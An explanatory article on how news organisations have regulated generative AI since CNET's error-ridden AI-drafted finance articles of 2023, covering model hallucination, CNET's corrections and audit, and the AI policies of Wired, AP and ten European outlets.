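# Newsroom rules on generative AI since the CNET corrections of 2023: human fact-checking and limits to assistive use

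## What do newsroom rules on generative AI regulate?

Newsroom rules on generative AI are written policies on how a news organisation's journalists may use software that produces new text, images or sound on request. Most date from 2023 or later. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made such software familiar, in November 2022. Two months later, the technology site CNET corrected 41 of 77 finance articles that an AI tool had drafted and that, by CNET's account, an editor had fact-checked. The Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, issued its rules in August 2023, and *AP creates AI guidelines* (Bauder, 2023) counted it among a handful of news organisations that had begun to write any. AP barred its staff from using generative AI to create publishable content and told them to vet the software's output as they would material from any other source.

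Most later policies also require a person to check what AI produces, and they let AI help journalists but not write the journalism. How demanding either rule is depends on how the software fails and on what the newsroom means by checking.

### Language models and hallucination

The text tools that these rules cover are language models. A developer builds one by adjusting a program on a very large collection of text until it predicts each word well from the words before it. To write, the model estimates how likely each possible next word is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Usually several words would fit. *BOW* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about next words, gives the example of a sentence that opens "Mary is a", which could continue with "nurse" or "doctor". A model can pick either one without any information about Mary. Many products now add a web search,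 which gives the model documents to work from, but the model still produces its wording by predicting words in the same way.

A hallucination is fluent output that is false or that the source given to the model does not support. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model of the time for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as Kalai was born in the autumn.

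Their explanation has two parts, the first of which concerns the initial training on text. Birthdays, unlike spelling, follow no pattern that a model can learn from millions of examples. If a person's birthday appears once in the training text, or never, the model has little basis for choosing the right date over the 364 wrong ones, even though it has learned what a sentence about a birthday looks like. Kalai and colleagues consider how often the same model would err if it were used to sort true statements from false ones. They prove that the model's rate of false output is, roughly, at least twice that error rate. It follows that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from this stage should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if the text contained no errors.

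Most of the tests developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that abstains, just as a student who guesses on an exam outscores one who leaves questions blank. This scoring works against later training, which ought to cure the problem by teaching the model to admit ignorance.

Researchers disagree about how far hallucination can be cured. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input, but also cites evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues expect a change in scoring to help. They ran their examples in May 2025, and stronger models have since replaced the ones they used. For editors, the form of hallucinations is as much a problem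 as their frequency, because a model tends to guess "September 30" rather than "sometime in autumn", without the vagueness that would normally make an editor suspicious.

A model can also make mistakes when the prompt contains the facts it needs. In ten separate trials, the model that had invented the birthdays was asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered two or three, when there is one. So a reporter who pastes in a court judgment and asks for a summary still needs to check the summary against the judgment.

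### Template automation

For years before ChatGPT, news organisations published stories made with template automation, a quite different kind of software that fills fixed sentences with figures from a database. AP announced in June 2014 that it would use template automation for company earnings reports, and expected to go from 300 such stories a quarter to as many as 4,400 (Poynter, 2014). *How automation helps the AP write earnings stories* (Roush, 2015) explains that analysts at Zacks Investment Research collect the numbers from company filings, share prices and press releases, and a program from Automated Insights assembles the story by rules that AP journalists helped to set.

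People wrote alternative wordings for the Associated Press' earnings stories in advance, and the figures determine which one appears. In *Netflix beats 2Q profit forecasts*, the results "exceeded Wall Street expectations", while in a later story they "did not meet Wall Street expectations". In both stories, the next sentence gives the average estimate of analysts surveyed by Zacks, 14 in the first and 13 in the second.

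Such a system cannot invent an analyst, but it can fail in two other ways, the first of which is bad data. In *Automated earnings stories multiply*, Philana Patterson, the AP editor in charge, told White that almost all the remaining errors came from numbers someone had entered wrongly at the start, and that the automated reports contained far fewer errors than the handwritten ones had. This was AP's assessment of its own project. A few months later, an automated AP story reported that Netflix had earned 6 cents a share and had badly missed a forecast of 32 cents, when analysts had in fact expected 4 cents. Netflix had just split each share into seven, and Splinter's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?* suggested that the software had used forecasts from before the split, though AP had not yet established the cause.

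Templates are the other weak point. In August 2023 the *Columbus Dispatch*, an Ohio newspaper owned by the Gannett chain, published a football result with a placeholder in capital letters where each team's mascot should have been. Gannett paused the project. According to Axios's *Dispatch pauses AI sports writing program* (2023), the company did not answer when asked whether its newsrooms had reviewed the reports before publication. In On the Media's *The Story Behind Gannett's AI Debacle*, Jay Allred, co-founder of the supplier, Lede AI, blamed bugs in code written for Gannett. Readers had also mocked the phrase "close encounters of the athletic kind". Allred said a person had written it and it had been in the database for years. The interviewer found it, or something like it, in more than 140 of that year's articles on Allred's own news site. Lede AI deleted the phrase.

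Newsroom rules on generative AI generally ask for a person to review each piece, whereas template automation needed people mainly to test the system. An error in a template recurs across stories, and one fix to the template removes it from all of them, so AP could stop reading every story once testing was done. *AP uses automation to increase story output tenfold* reports that AP journalists compared each automated story with the company's press release during testing, fixed the bugs, and from October 2014 let the stories go straight to subscribers. With a language model, a hundred accurate articles do not establish that the next one contains nothing invented.

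### Copy editing, human review and fact-checking

In a conventional newsroom, a reporter gathers the facts, writes the story and files it to an editor. The editor asks where claims come from, cuts and reorders the text, and may send the story back. A copy editor then corrects the language, applies the house style, and queries names, dates and sums that look wrong. Finally, an authorized person publishes the story, though at a small site one person may do all of this in twenty minutes.

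Even review by a second person is less common than the sequence suggests. Scott Maier, a journalism researcher at the University of Oregon, describes in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk* a print tradition of editing every story for "accuracy, style, taste and libel". But he also cites a survey, published in 2009, of 155 American newspapers, only half of which always copy-edited the stories they put online.

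Human review here means that a person reads and approves a text before publication, however thoroughly. A fact-check is stricter because the checker compares each factual claim with a source independent of the text. Suppose a draft says that a councillor, first elected in 2011, voted against the budget. A copy editor checks that the councillor's name is spelled the same way throughout. A reviewer can approve the sentence if it seems plausible, but a fact-checker compares the year with the election results and the vote with the minutes of the meeting.

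Few outlets employ people to do only that. Dedicated fact-checkers work mainly at magazines: *The New Yorker* and the German weekly *Der Spiegel* are the best-known cases. Daily newspapers, news agencies and websites mostly hold the reporter responsible for the facts and rely on editors to ask good questions. (Organisations such as PolitiFact do a different job under the same name. They test the public statements of politicians and others, and not the unpublished copy of a newsroom.)

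A rule that requires a human check may require only that someone review the text, without verifying its facts. Reisjå and Løvlie (2026), in *The GenAI Catch-22*, followed the four Norwegian news organisations with the largest online readership through the 2025 election year. All four had guidelines that required a person to approve AI-generated content before publication and any exception to be clearly labelled. The tabloid *Dagbladet* also told reporters that they must know the story they fed into the software and carefully review everything that came out. A conscientious reporter might treat that as an order to fact-check, but someone in a hurry could comply by reading the draft through.

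The conventional arrangement works tolerably well without fact-checkers because the reporter has notes, recordings and documents, and can tell the editor where a claim came from. A draft from a language model may come with links if the product searches the web, but nobody interviewed anyone for it. Once the draft exists, someone has to do the work that a reporter normally does before writing.

### What a correction records

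A correction is a published notice of an error in an article and of what the newsroom changed. Some are a single line, such as the Associated Press notice that a research firm named in a Netflix story was Third Bridge, "not Third Bride". Others reprint the whole amended article, as Liedtke's *Correction* does after a human AP reporter put Netflix's share split in the wrong week. The same split apparently caused the error in the automated story.

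Published corrections are a poor measure of how many errors newspapers make. Maier and Philip Meyer asked sources for local stories in 22 American newspapers whether the stories were accurate, and the sources found at least one error in more than 59 per cent of them. In a follow-up, Maier traced 1,220 stories that sources had called factually wrong in ten dailies. The newspapers had published corrections for 23 of them, or just under 2 per cent. Slate concluded that the average paper should give corrections fifty times the space.

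That conclusion is too hasty, because many of the errors were trivial and the sources were judging coverage of their own affairs. The reasons for the gap are more instructive than its size. Only about one in ten sources told the newspaper about the mistake. Some of the others saw no point in doing so, and some feared reprisal. Of the 130 stories in which sources said they had reported an inaccuracy to the newspaper, only four received a correction. Websites can also change an article without posting a notice. Journalists may also not know that they made a mistake, an explanation that the News Literacy Project's *Did You Know?* takes from the same research.

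A rise in corrections can therefore be a good sign, because it may mean that a newsroom is finding more of its mistakes rather than making more. After National Public Radio, the American broadcaster, adopted a stricter policy on finding and correcting mistakes, its corrections page gained nearly as many entries in one month as in the two years before, according to Maier. Similarly, an outlet that uses AI and publishes few corrections may have made few errors, or it may not have looked hard for them.

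### Assistive and generative use

The other demand in the rules is that AI should help journalists but not write for them, which requires distinguishing assistive use from writing. In assistive use, a journalist writes the article and uses AI for tasks around it. The most common example is transcribing a recorded interview. Another is asking a chatbot for possible interview questions. Insider's editor-in-chief suggested this to staff in 2023, in the same note that required them to write every word of their stories themselves.

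Generative use means using AI to produce text, images or sound for the audience. *Dagbladet* has a tool that drafts a story within seconds from one published by another outlet, such as the *Daily Mail*. The reporter then fixes the draft "a bit", in the words of the paper's AI manager, and posts it. Despite these edits, the tool is not assistive, because the model still wrote most of the published text. The broadcaster TV2 offered a video chatbot in which an avatar of one of its news anchors answered questions about the 2024 American presidential election. Headlines and suggested rewordings are harder to classify, and newsrooms disagree about them.

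Most journalists now use AI for something. *Journalists using AI to save time but don't want AI-generated pitches* (Abramo, 2026) reports the results of a survey of nearly 1,900 journalists in 19 markets, which Cision, a company that sells public relations software, conducted for its 2026 report. In the survey, 21 per cent said they did not use AI tools, down from 33 per cent a year earlier. The leading uses were brainstorming angles and questions (48 per cent), research and fact-checking (43 per cent) and transcribing or summarising interviews (41 per cent). The use of AI for research and fact-checking deserves some suspicion, because a model's answer is not an independent source, although it may lead to one. RBR's *Shrinking Newsrooms Push Journalists Deeper Into AI Adoption* notes that 49 per cent of respondents to the same survey named a lack of resources among their main challenges,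 up from 29 per cent in 2025.

The Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms* has a better sample, though an older one. It surveyed 1,004 British journalists between August and November 2024 and covered a broader range of technology, including simple automation. About 56 per cent used AI at work at least weekly, and 16 per cent had never done so. At least once a month, 49 per cent used it for transcription or captions, 16 per cent to generate parts of articles such as headlines, and 10 per cent to generate first drafts. Only 44 per cent said their main outlet had rules on human oversight of AI.

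## What went wrong with CNET's AI-written finance articles?

In November 2022 CNET Money, the personal finance desk of the American technology site CNET, began publishing articles drafted by an AI tool. The first was dated 11 November, and by 9 January there were 73, according to Candid.Technology's *CNET is publishing AI-generated articles*. They answered simple questions that people type into a search engine, such as how to close a bank account, or whether to break a certificate of deposit (a savings account with a fixed term, or CD) early for a better rate. CNET eventually put the total at 77, about 1 per cent of everything the site published in that period.

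CNET did not announce the test. After it became public, Gizmodo noted that CNET reporter Jackson Ryan had written in December that ChatGPT "definitely can't do the job of a journalist".

### How CNET Money produced the articles

CNET's editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, gave the best account of the workflow in an audit note published on 25 January (CNET, 2023). Editors first generated an outline, which the tool turned into a draft. The editors then expanded, added to and edited the draft. CNET described the tool as an "internally designed AI engine" and said it was not ChatGPT.

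CNET's owner, Red Ventures, had built the tool. Sato reported in *CNET pauses publishing AI-written stories after disclosure controversy* that Lance Davis, a Red Ventures vice president, described it to staff on a call. Davis said editors could choose which domains, and which sections of them, the tool pulled data from, and could combine its text with their own writing or reporting. On the same call, Lindsey Turrentine, CNET's executive in charge of content, declined to answer questions about the tool's training data.

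Editors at CNET Money had no reporter to ask about a doubtful claim. The person who outlined the article also reworked the draft, vouched for its accuracy and shared the byline. CNET never said whether anyone else routinely read the text before publication. It had fewer people to do so because it had laid off dozens of employees in several rounds in 2022, including some on the copy team, according to The Verge, a rival technology site.

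CNET also used template automation, which is easy to confuse with the AI tool. A former employee told The Verge that a program called Wordsmith, which staff nicknamed "Mortgotron", had helped produce the daily mortgage-rate stories for at least a year and a half. Guglielmo complained on the staff call that some writers had conflated the two systems and made the routine task of inserting interest rates look devious. The systems were indeed different, but CNET's own staff could not always tell which stories had come from software, and several told The Verge that they had learned little about either system.

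### Red Ventures, search traffic and affiliate fees

Red Ventures, a media and marketing company backed by private equity, also owned the finance sites Bankrate and CreditCards.com, which published AI-written articles too. The Verge reported that the company publishes pages meant to rank highly in Google for searches by people who may be about to buy something. The pages carry affiliate links, and when a reader follows one and signs up for a credit card or a loan, the lender pays a fee. Affiliate industry sites put the fee for a credit card at around $250, and a 2021 *New York Times* article on Red Ventures put it as high as $900.

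With fees of that size, a cheaply produced explainer needs few sign-ups to pay for itself, so a company can afford to publish a great many. Managers gave staff a gentler but compatible explanation, which was that the tool would take on "dull SEO-friendly topics" (SEO, or search engine optimisation, means shaping a page to rank well) and free writers for more thoughtful work.

The AI tool was meant to save time, which left little room for slow fact-checking. No report has shown that Red Ventures told editors to hurry, but tracing every claim in every article to an independent source would probably have used up the time saved.

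Search rankings also influenced CNET's decision to delete old articles later in 2023. According to an internal memo quoted by Gizmodo, removing them "sends a signal to Google that says CNET is fresh".

### Exposure in January 2023

An online marketer, Gael Breton, noticed the articles in January, and Frank Landymore of the technology site Futurism reported on them. The byline was "CNET Money Staff", and readers had to click on it to see that the article came from "automation technology", according to Roush (2023), whose *CNET is using AI to write stories* quoted Landymore's report on 12 January. Bankrate had been even less open, publishing one article the previous May under a human writer's name and later changing the byline to an AI author without changing the text.

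Guglielmo responded with a first note to readers. By then the desk had published about 75 of the articles, which she called a test of whether an "AI assist" could help busy reporters and editors. CNET said every article on the site was "reviewed, fact-checked and edited by an editor with topical expertise" before publication, whatever tools had been used. Readers who found the text behind the old byline had already been told that CNET's editorial staff had reviewed, fact-checked and edited the article.

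CNET then made the disclosure visible without a click and shortened the byline to "CNET Money". TheWrap's *CNET Removes the Word 'Staff' From Bylines of Dozens of AI-Generated Stories* linked the change to an argument over what "staff" meant when software had written the draft. At that point, there had been little discussion of the articles' accuracy.

### The errors in "What Is Compound Interest?"

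One example in Guglielmo's first note was an explainer called "What Is Compound Interest?" InsideHook's *CNET's AI-Assisted Articles Are Making Big Mistakes* dates it 12 January, so CNET published it when outsiders were already looking closely at its AI work. Futurism's *CNET's Article-Writing AI Is Already Publishing Very Dumb Errors* (2023) found three mistakes in it.

The most conspicuous was in the main example. To calculate compound interest, the article offered a formula which in ordinary notation is

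*B = P(1 + r/n)^(nt)*

where *P* is the deposit, *r* the annual interest rate, *n* the number of times a year that the bank adds interest, and *t* the number of years. For $10,000 at 3 per cent, compounded once a year, the formula gives $10,300 after one year. That figure is the balance. The interest is the balance minus the deposit, or $300. The article had the saver earning $10,300, more than thirty times too much.

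The article also stated that on a $25,000 car loan at 4 per cent "you'll pay a flat $1,000 in interest per year". A borrower would pay that much only if the debt stayed at $25,000 all year. On an ordinary car loan, each monthly payment reduces the debt, and the lender charges interest only on what remains. The table below illustrates this for a loan repaid in 60 equal monthly payments of about $460. The calculation is not CNET's or Futurism's.

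| Year | Debt at start of year | Interest paid in the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25,000 | $916 |
| 2 | $20,391 | $728 |
| 3 | $15,595 | $533 |
| 4 | $10,603 | $330 |
| 5 | $5,407 | $118 |
| Total | | $2,625 |

A flat $1,000 a year would come to $5,000 over five years, almost twice the real interest. A beginner also wouldn't learn from the description that repaying early saves interest, which is perhaps the most useful thing to know about such a loan. Michael Dowling, a finance professor in Dublin whom Futurism consulted, called the description "absolutely" wrong.

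The third mistake was the article's claim that a one-year certificate of deposit compounds only once, at the end of the term. Futurism found one from Chase that compounded daily and one from Capital One that compounded monthly. The difference in earnings is small, since $10,000 at 3 per cent earns $304.53 in a year with daily compounding and $300 with annual compounding. But anyone could have disproved the claim by looking at a bank's website.

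After Futurism asked about these passages, CNET apparently found another error itself, in a comparison of savings accounts. An annual percentage yield (APY) includes compounding within the year, which an annual percentage rate (APR) leaves out. The article had compared one account's APR with another's APY and then advised readers to consider how often each compounded, although a yield already takes that into account. CNET changed APY to APR, and the advice then made sense, because an account paying 3 per cent compounded daily yields slightly more than one paying 3.02 per cent compounded annually.

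CNET posted a 163-word correction at 1.55 pm Pacific time on 16 January. Vice's *CNET Defends Use of AI Blogger After Embarrassing 163-Word Correction* reported that it covered five errors, because the confusion of balance and interest had occurred in more than one passage.

Countless textbooks and bank websites explain compound interest correctly, so a language model has much more to go on than it does for an obscure fact like a stranger's birthday. The $10,300 in the main example is the right answer to a slightly different question, which may be why the sentence read smoothly. An editor with expertise in personal finance should have known the correct facts without looking them up. Futurism suggested that editors who approve one machine-written explainer after another may stop concentrating, as safety drivers in self-driving cars do.

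The article was most likely to mislead the readers CNET had written it for. Futurism observed that only someone who knew very little about saving would want such a basic explanation, and that person would be the least able to see that the $10,300 figure was absurd.

### The pause and the audit

CNET put a notice on almost all the AI-drafted articles that it was reviewing them for accuracy. New ones seem to have stopped appearing on Wednesday 18 January. On a call that Friday, managers told staff they were pausing AI-generated articles at CNET, Bankrate and CreditCards.com "for now". "We didn't do it in secret," Guglielmo told them. "We did it quietly."

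Her note about the audit followed on 25 January. CBS News' *CNET's decision to write stories with AI backfires* pointed out that it gave neither the total number of corrected articles nor the number of serious corrections. The familiar figure of 41 corrected articles out of 77, or 53 per cent, comes from The Verge's *CNET found errors in more than half of its AI-written stories*.

CNET corrected 53 per cent of the articles, but not all of the corrections involved false statements. Guglielmo wrote that a "small number" of articles had needed substantial correction. Several others had what she called minor issues: incomplete company names, transposed numbers, and wording that senior editors found vague. In some notices, including the one on the article about closing a bank account, CNET said only that it had "replaced phrases that were not entirely original". CNET never published the number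 of articles in each group, so the share with a false statement of fact is unknown.

The word "minor" may also be misleading. A missing "Inc." is harmless, but transposed digits can turn an interest rate of 1.5 per cent into 5.1. Guglielmo's description is not detailed enough to establish whether CNET's transposed numbers were errors of that kind.

The remaining 36 articles were not necessarily sound. The CNET Money editorial team, which had approved the articles, also audited them. It presumably checked them more carefully the second time, with much of the technology press watching, but CNET reported no outside review of the results. CNET also did not audit a matching set of articles by human writers, so the 53 per cent figure does not show how much worse the tool was than a person.

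### Why the plagiarism check failed

CNET had a plagiarism checker, software that compares a draft with published text. Guglielmo wrote that in a "handful" of articles, either the editor had not used the checker properly or it had missed sentences and parts of sentences that closely resembled someone else's.

A few days before, Futurism had put pressure on CNET by reporting that its articles resembled earlier ones elsewhere in structure and phrasing. Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles* gives one example, a piece on overdraft fees with almost the same wording as an article in Forbes Advisor. The Daily Beast's *CNET's AI-Generated Articles Riddled With Errors and Plagiarism* describes passages in which synonyms had replaced some of the original words. It also quotes Jeff Schatten, a professor at Washington and Lee University, who thought the tool was "just lifting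 more or less word for word from existing stories".

The difference between those two descriptions matters because plagiarism checkers generally look for runs of words that also occur in another text. A checker should flag a sentence copied whole, if somebody runs it. If every fourth or fifth word is different, the matching runs are short, and the checker may report nothing even though a person comparing the two articles would see the resemblance at once. CNET did not say which kind of failure was more common.

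Futurism's *News Site Admits AI Journalist Plagiarized and Made Stuff Up* (2023) accused Guglielmo of blaming the editor and excusing the AI. That is a little unfair, because her sentence also offered another explanation. Engadget thought the editors were responsible, because software cannot know it is breaking an ethical rule and the editors were there to verify that its text was original. Yet an editor who gets a clean result from a checker has little reason to look for the source of a bland sentence about overdraft fees. Someone at Red Ventures chose the checker, and the company later said that a more accurate one was available.

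### The failure of a promised fact-check

On paper, CNET required from the beginning that someone who knew the subject fact-check its AI-written articles. The case is therefore evidence of how such a safeguard can fail, but it cannot show what happens without one.

It is unclear what the editors did, because CNET has published no record of their checks. They may have compared each claim with an independent source and still missed the errors, or they may have only read the drafts for sense and improved the prose. The second possibility seems likelier for the compound-interest article, because checking one bank's terms would have shown that the claim about certificates of deposit was wrong, and a loan calculator would have shown the same for the car loan. If so, CNET told readers the article had been fact-checked when editors had reviewed only its sense and style.

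CNET's defence was that people are fallible too. A spokesperson told Futurism that CNET was reviewing all the AI-assisted articles for inaccuracies that editors had missed, "as humans make mistakes, too". Guglielmo made a similar point in a heading of her audit note, "AI engines, like humans, make mistakes". Newspapers do correct human errors every day, but this is a weak defence of the workflow. The human editor was there to catch the tool's mistakes, so if editors are fallible, that is a reason to doubt the arrangement. The spokesperson did not answer Futurism's question about how confident CNET was in its other AI articles.

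There is also some evidence that the company knew about the tool's flaws. Futurism reported that a person who had attended a Red Ventures meeting about them told The Verge that those in charge were "well aware of the fact that the AI plagiarized and hallucinated". The person also said that reducing plagiarism had been one of the aims during development. These claims come from one anonymous source, and CNET did not respond to Futurism's request for comment. They are still plausible, because a company that expected original text would hardly have needed to work on reducing plagiarism.

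On her last day at CNET, senior editor Rae Hodge sent hundreds of colleagues an email saying that subscribers to a cybersecurity newsletter were receiving AI-written material without attribution, and that some of it contained errors that "could cause direct harm to readers". The Verge obtained the email.

### The planned restart

Guglielmo had promised in the audit note that CNET would use the tool again once it was confident it could prevent "both human and AI errors". About a month after the pause, Red Ventures was preparing to restart it. In *CNET's Owner Preparing to Restart Publishing AI-Generated Content*, Harrison Dupré described leaked audio of a meeting where executives explained what would change.

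Cameron Hurta, the managing editor for AI-powered content, said the company had replaced its plagiarism-checking service with a more accurate one. The writing tool would add the web addresses of sources to its drafts, which would have given editors a starting point for checking claims. It would also score each draft for "AI likeness", which Hurta said would help ensure that the text "still reads human-like" and did not "get tagged as being AI content". Harrison Dupré took this to be a worry about Google. The score would not measure whether a draft was true, and a more natural style might make errors harder to notice.

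Davis promised that an "expert review board" would fact-check every AI-generated article and that he would then review each one himself. CNET had told readers it was already doing something close to the first of these checks. Davis also acknowledged that experts had so far reviewed "most" of Bankrate's AI articles, "but not all of them". When asked whether a vice president normally reviewed articles before publication, Red Ventures replied that Davis was a member of the newsroom.

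Meanwhile, Red Ventures cut jobs at CNET again, Sato reported in *CNET is doing big layoffs*. A former employee had told The Verge in January that the staff feared Red Ventures more than AI.

### The policy of June 2023

CNET published a formal AI policy in June 2023. *CNET overhauls AI policy and updates past stories* (Roush, 2023) summarised The Verge's report on it, and news coverage focused on the commitment that no CNET story would be written entirely by AI. CNET also named its tool RAMP, for Responsible AI Machine Partner, and went back to update the dozens of AI-drafted explainers from the winter. The staff union objected to the new guidelines, according to Engadget's *CNET's new guidelines for AI journalism met with union pushback*.

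CNET's commitment not to publish stories written entirely by AI was narrower than it sounded. MediaPost's *CNET Issues Guidelines, Saying It Will Not Write Entire Articles With AI* quoted CNET as saying that none of its stories "have been or will be completely written by an AI". That claim covered past stories, including the 77 finance articles, which CNET did not regard as wholly AI-written because editors had outlined and edited them. The commitment would therefore have allowed all 77, including the article on compound interest.

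Other parts of the policy did make changes. In the version updated in July 2024, CNET (2023) promises to disclose text from its in-house AI tools in a secondary byline at the top of the page. The same rule applies when a significant portion of the information on a page comes from AI, apart from standard aids such as autocorrect and transcription. Staff are to be trained in accurate sourcing before they use a new tool. CNET rules out AI for hands-on product tests and does not publish AI-generated images or video except to show what such tools can do.

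The policy also moves RAMP away from general knowledge and towards CNET's own material. It gives the example of a guide to internet providers in Bismarck, North Dakota. RAMP collected speeds, prices and availability from a proprietary database and drafted text after training on CNET's archive. A staff writer then reviewed, fact-checked and added to the draft. The model can still copy a price wrongly, but the writer can check each price against a known record, which makes this a better use of a language model than an explainer on compound interest.

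The policy's wording on fact-checking is looser than that of CNET's first note in January 2023. Under the policy, everything CNET publishes must be factual, original and "edited by a human". AI-generated content must be drawn from CNET's own data or published work, "or" be carefully fact-checked by an editor. Taken literally, the "or" lets an editor skip the fact-check when the material comes from CNET's archive. CNET may not have meant that, and elsewhere the policy describes AI text as edited and fact-checked, but a policy written after this failure should be clear about it.

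By July 2024, CNET was no longer "actively publishing" new articles under the RAMP byline, but it kept the option of doing so with a disclosure.

### CNET's reputation and its new owner

Wikipedia's volunteer editors moved CNET from their trusted to their untrusted sources. According to a discussion on TechPowerUp, a computer hardware forum, the downgrade covers only some CNET articles, depending on when they were published. A participant added that anyone citing an older article should link to an Internet Archive copy, because CNET had deleted so many.

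In August 2024 Red Ventures agreed to sell CNET to Ziff Davis for a little over $100 million, according to Axios' *Red Ventures sells CNET to Ziff Davis* (2024). CBS had paid $1.8 billion for CNET in 2008, and Red Ventures had paid $500 million for it and a few smaller properties in 2020. The Verge's report on the sale cited the AI articles as one reason for CNET's poor image. The articles can explain only a small part of the fall in price, since most of it came before the test began. Ziff Davis still owned CNET in May 2026, according to *Dwell, Domino And Business Of Home Acquired By Ziff Davis* (Chowdhry, 2026).

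The July 2024 version of CNET's AI policy dates from the last weeks of Red Ventures' ownership. Ziff Davis, the next owner, may be stricter. A web page titled *We will not produce or publish AI-written content* presents that as the position of Ziff Davis's chief executive, Vivek Shah, in an interview with Worth Media. The page is unreliable, however, because its biography of Shah describes him turning his company into a maker of games based on Indian mythology.

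CNET Money produced its explainers to attract search traffic, which has since become harder to get. Ziff Davis lost 37 per cent of its visits from Google, according to Rijo (2026) in *Ziff Davis loses 37% of Google traffic*. Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written answers above its search results, had shown the company's sites 2.7 billion times, about ten times as often as people clicked through to them.

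## What rules did news organisations adopt?

*Wired*, the American technology magazine, published rules on generative AI about five weeks after CNET announced the results of its audit. In Nieman Lab's *Wired tells readers what it will use generative AI for* (2023), Sarah Scire wrote that she had not seen an official AI policy from any other news outlet. The policies that followed range from banning AI text altogether to letting AI write whole articles if an editor approves them. Nearly all require a person to oversee the software, but many don't specify what that person has to do.

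### Wired's ban on AI text

Gideon Lichfield, *Wired*'s global editorial director at the time, wrote that the magazine "does not publish stories with text generated by AI". The ban covered snippets as well as whole stories, and Lichfield's example was a few boilerplate sentences on how the gene-editing technique CRISPR works. The ban also applied to editing by AI and to newsletters written by editorial staff, but not to marketing emails. *Wired* would treat a writer's undisclosed use of AI to create text for publication as "tantamount to plagiarism". The one exception, Fortune (2023) reported, was for stories in which the use of AI is the whole point.

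*Wired* allowed AI to suggest headlines, social media posts and story ideas. It saw little risk in the headlines, because staff already wrote many suggestions by hand and an editor approved the final choice for accuracy. In early tests, some of the story ideas were false leads and others were dull. *Wired* ruled out AI-generated images and video, partly because artists and picture libraries were suing over them and partly because many photographers make their living selling to stock archives.

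Lichfield worried at first that the policy was too conservative. He then asked ChatGPT which American cities a reporter should visit to study predictive policing (the use of software to forecast crime), when each city had started using it, and for sources. ChatGPT supplied links to articles in local media, but none of them worked. Scire repeated the experiment with the same result. She guessed that ChatGPT could not search the web. A version of Bing built on OpenAI's technology did give her real links, so this problem was already starting to disappear. Better software does not answer Lichfield's other argument, that people who write for a living should keep looking for their own words.

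According to the summary site AI Directory, *Wired* still had the ban in 2026, when it retracted an extract from a book by an author named Rosenbaum. A reader had complained that the extract looked AI-written, and several AI detectors classified it as AI-written, though Rosenbaum denied that it was. The magazine retracted it even though its fact-checkers had already confirmed the quotations and facts, because its rule concerns who wrote a text as well as whether the text is true.

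### Three versions of the Associated Press standards

In August 2023, the Associated Press told staff to treat any output from a generative AI tool as "unvetted source material" and to apply AP's sourcing standards before publishing information from it. Amanda Barrett, the agency's vice-president for standards and inclusion, set out the rule in *Standards around generative AI*. If ChatGPT gives a reporter the year a company was founded, for example, the reporter needs to confirm it elsewhere, much as they would if it came from an unsolicited email.

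The standards also barred staff from using AI to add anything to, or remove anything from, AP's photos, video or audio. AP would use an AI-generated illustration only if it was the subject of a story, and would label it in the caption. AP urged staff to keep confidential material out of AI tools and to watch for AI-generated content in what other people sent to AP.

AP let staff experiment with ChatGPT, and Barrett's description of the ban on publishable content was slightly more permissive than the written rule. She told Poynter (2023), the news site of an American journalism institute, that a reporter might have ChatGPT summarise an article if someone edited the summary like any other copy before publication. AP did not yet have a measure of how well its AI-assisted reporting performed. A group of staff was to meet monthly to decide whether the standards needed to change.

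AP soon tried using generative AI to produce text for publication. America's Newspapers' *AP updates guidance on generative AI standards* lists three uses: translating AP's English stories into Spanish, summarising stories and suggesting headlines. In each case, an AP journalist writes the original story, and an AP journalist edits and vets the model's output. For translations, the editor is a member of the Spanish-language translation staff, and AP promised to label the result because a translation can change a story considerably.

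An AP editor checking a summary has an easier task than CNET's editors did, because the editor can compare each sentence with a story that a colleague has reported and edited.

AP widened the permitted uses of AI again in 2026. MediaPost's short July notice, *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026), lists early-stage research, translation, transcription, document summaries, and help with grammar, spelling, search optimisation, headlines and story summaries. AI may not replace original reporting, source verification, fact-checking or editorial judgement, and a journalist must review all output. In October, Patrick White's *AP Updates Newsroom Standards on AI* (2026) listed an AP announcement of updated standards, which may concern the same revision or a later one.

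Requiring journalists to "review" AI output is weaker than AP's older wording, which treated it as "unvetted source material". A journalist can review a summary of a 200-page report without opening the report, but could hardly apply AP's sourcing standards to the summary that way. Little has changed except the list of uses if AP has kept the older wording alongside the new, but if it has dropped that wording, staff have more AI output to check under a looser standard.

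### Ten European policies

*Local Differences, Global Lessons* (Kaffee, Atanasova and Rogers, 2025) compares the public guidelines on generative AI of ten European news organisations: *the Guardian*, the BBC and the *Financial Times* in Britain, *Der Spiegel* and *Süddeutsche Zeitung* in Germany, the Dutch news agency ANP, the Belgian-Dutch publisher Mediahuis, *Le Parisien* in France, the Swiss publisher Ringier and the Norwegian tabloid *VG*. Kaffee and colleagues chose them from two existing lists, one of them part of an earlier analysis of 52 organisations. They took the latest version of each policy, used Google Translate for those not in English, and recorded the uses each policy suggested and the warnings and rules it contained.

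All ten required human oversight. Kaffee and colleagues also write that all ten required journalists to declare their use of AI, although their summary table has no entry for ANP on that point.

The organisations agreed much less on accuracy. All ten required a person to oversee AI output, but only the BBC required that person to assess it for "accuracy and reliability". The *Financial Times*, ANP, *the Guardian*, *Der Spiegel* and Ringier warned that AI output could be false but did not make a rule about it. For the other four, Kaffee and colleagues recorded neither a warning nor a rule about factual errors. CNET's experience suggests that a requirement to check accuracy is worth writing down, even if an editor might well take it for granted.

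The ten also disagreed about whether AI may write articles. ANP and *Der Spiegel* allowed it under human supervision and required explicit editorial approval before publication. The *Financial Times*, *Le Parisien* and *Süddeutsche Zeitung* stated that people wrote all their articles. *Le Parisien* nevertheless permitted AI-generated images, as did ANP and *Der Spiegel*, while the *Financial Times* and *VG* prohibited photorealistic ones but accepted AI illustrations and graphics. No policy forbade using AI for transcription, grammar or data analysis.

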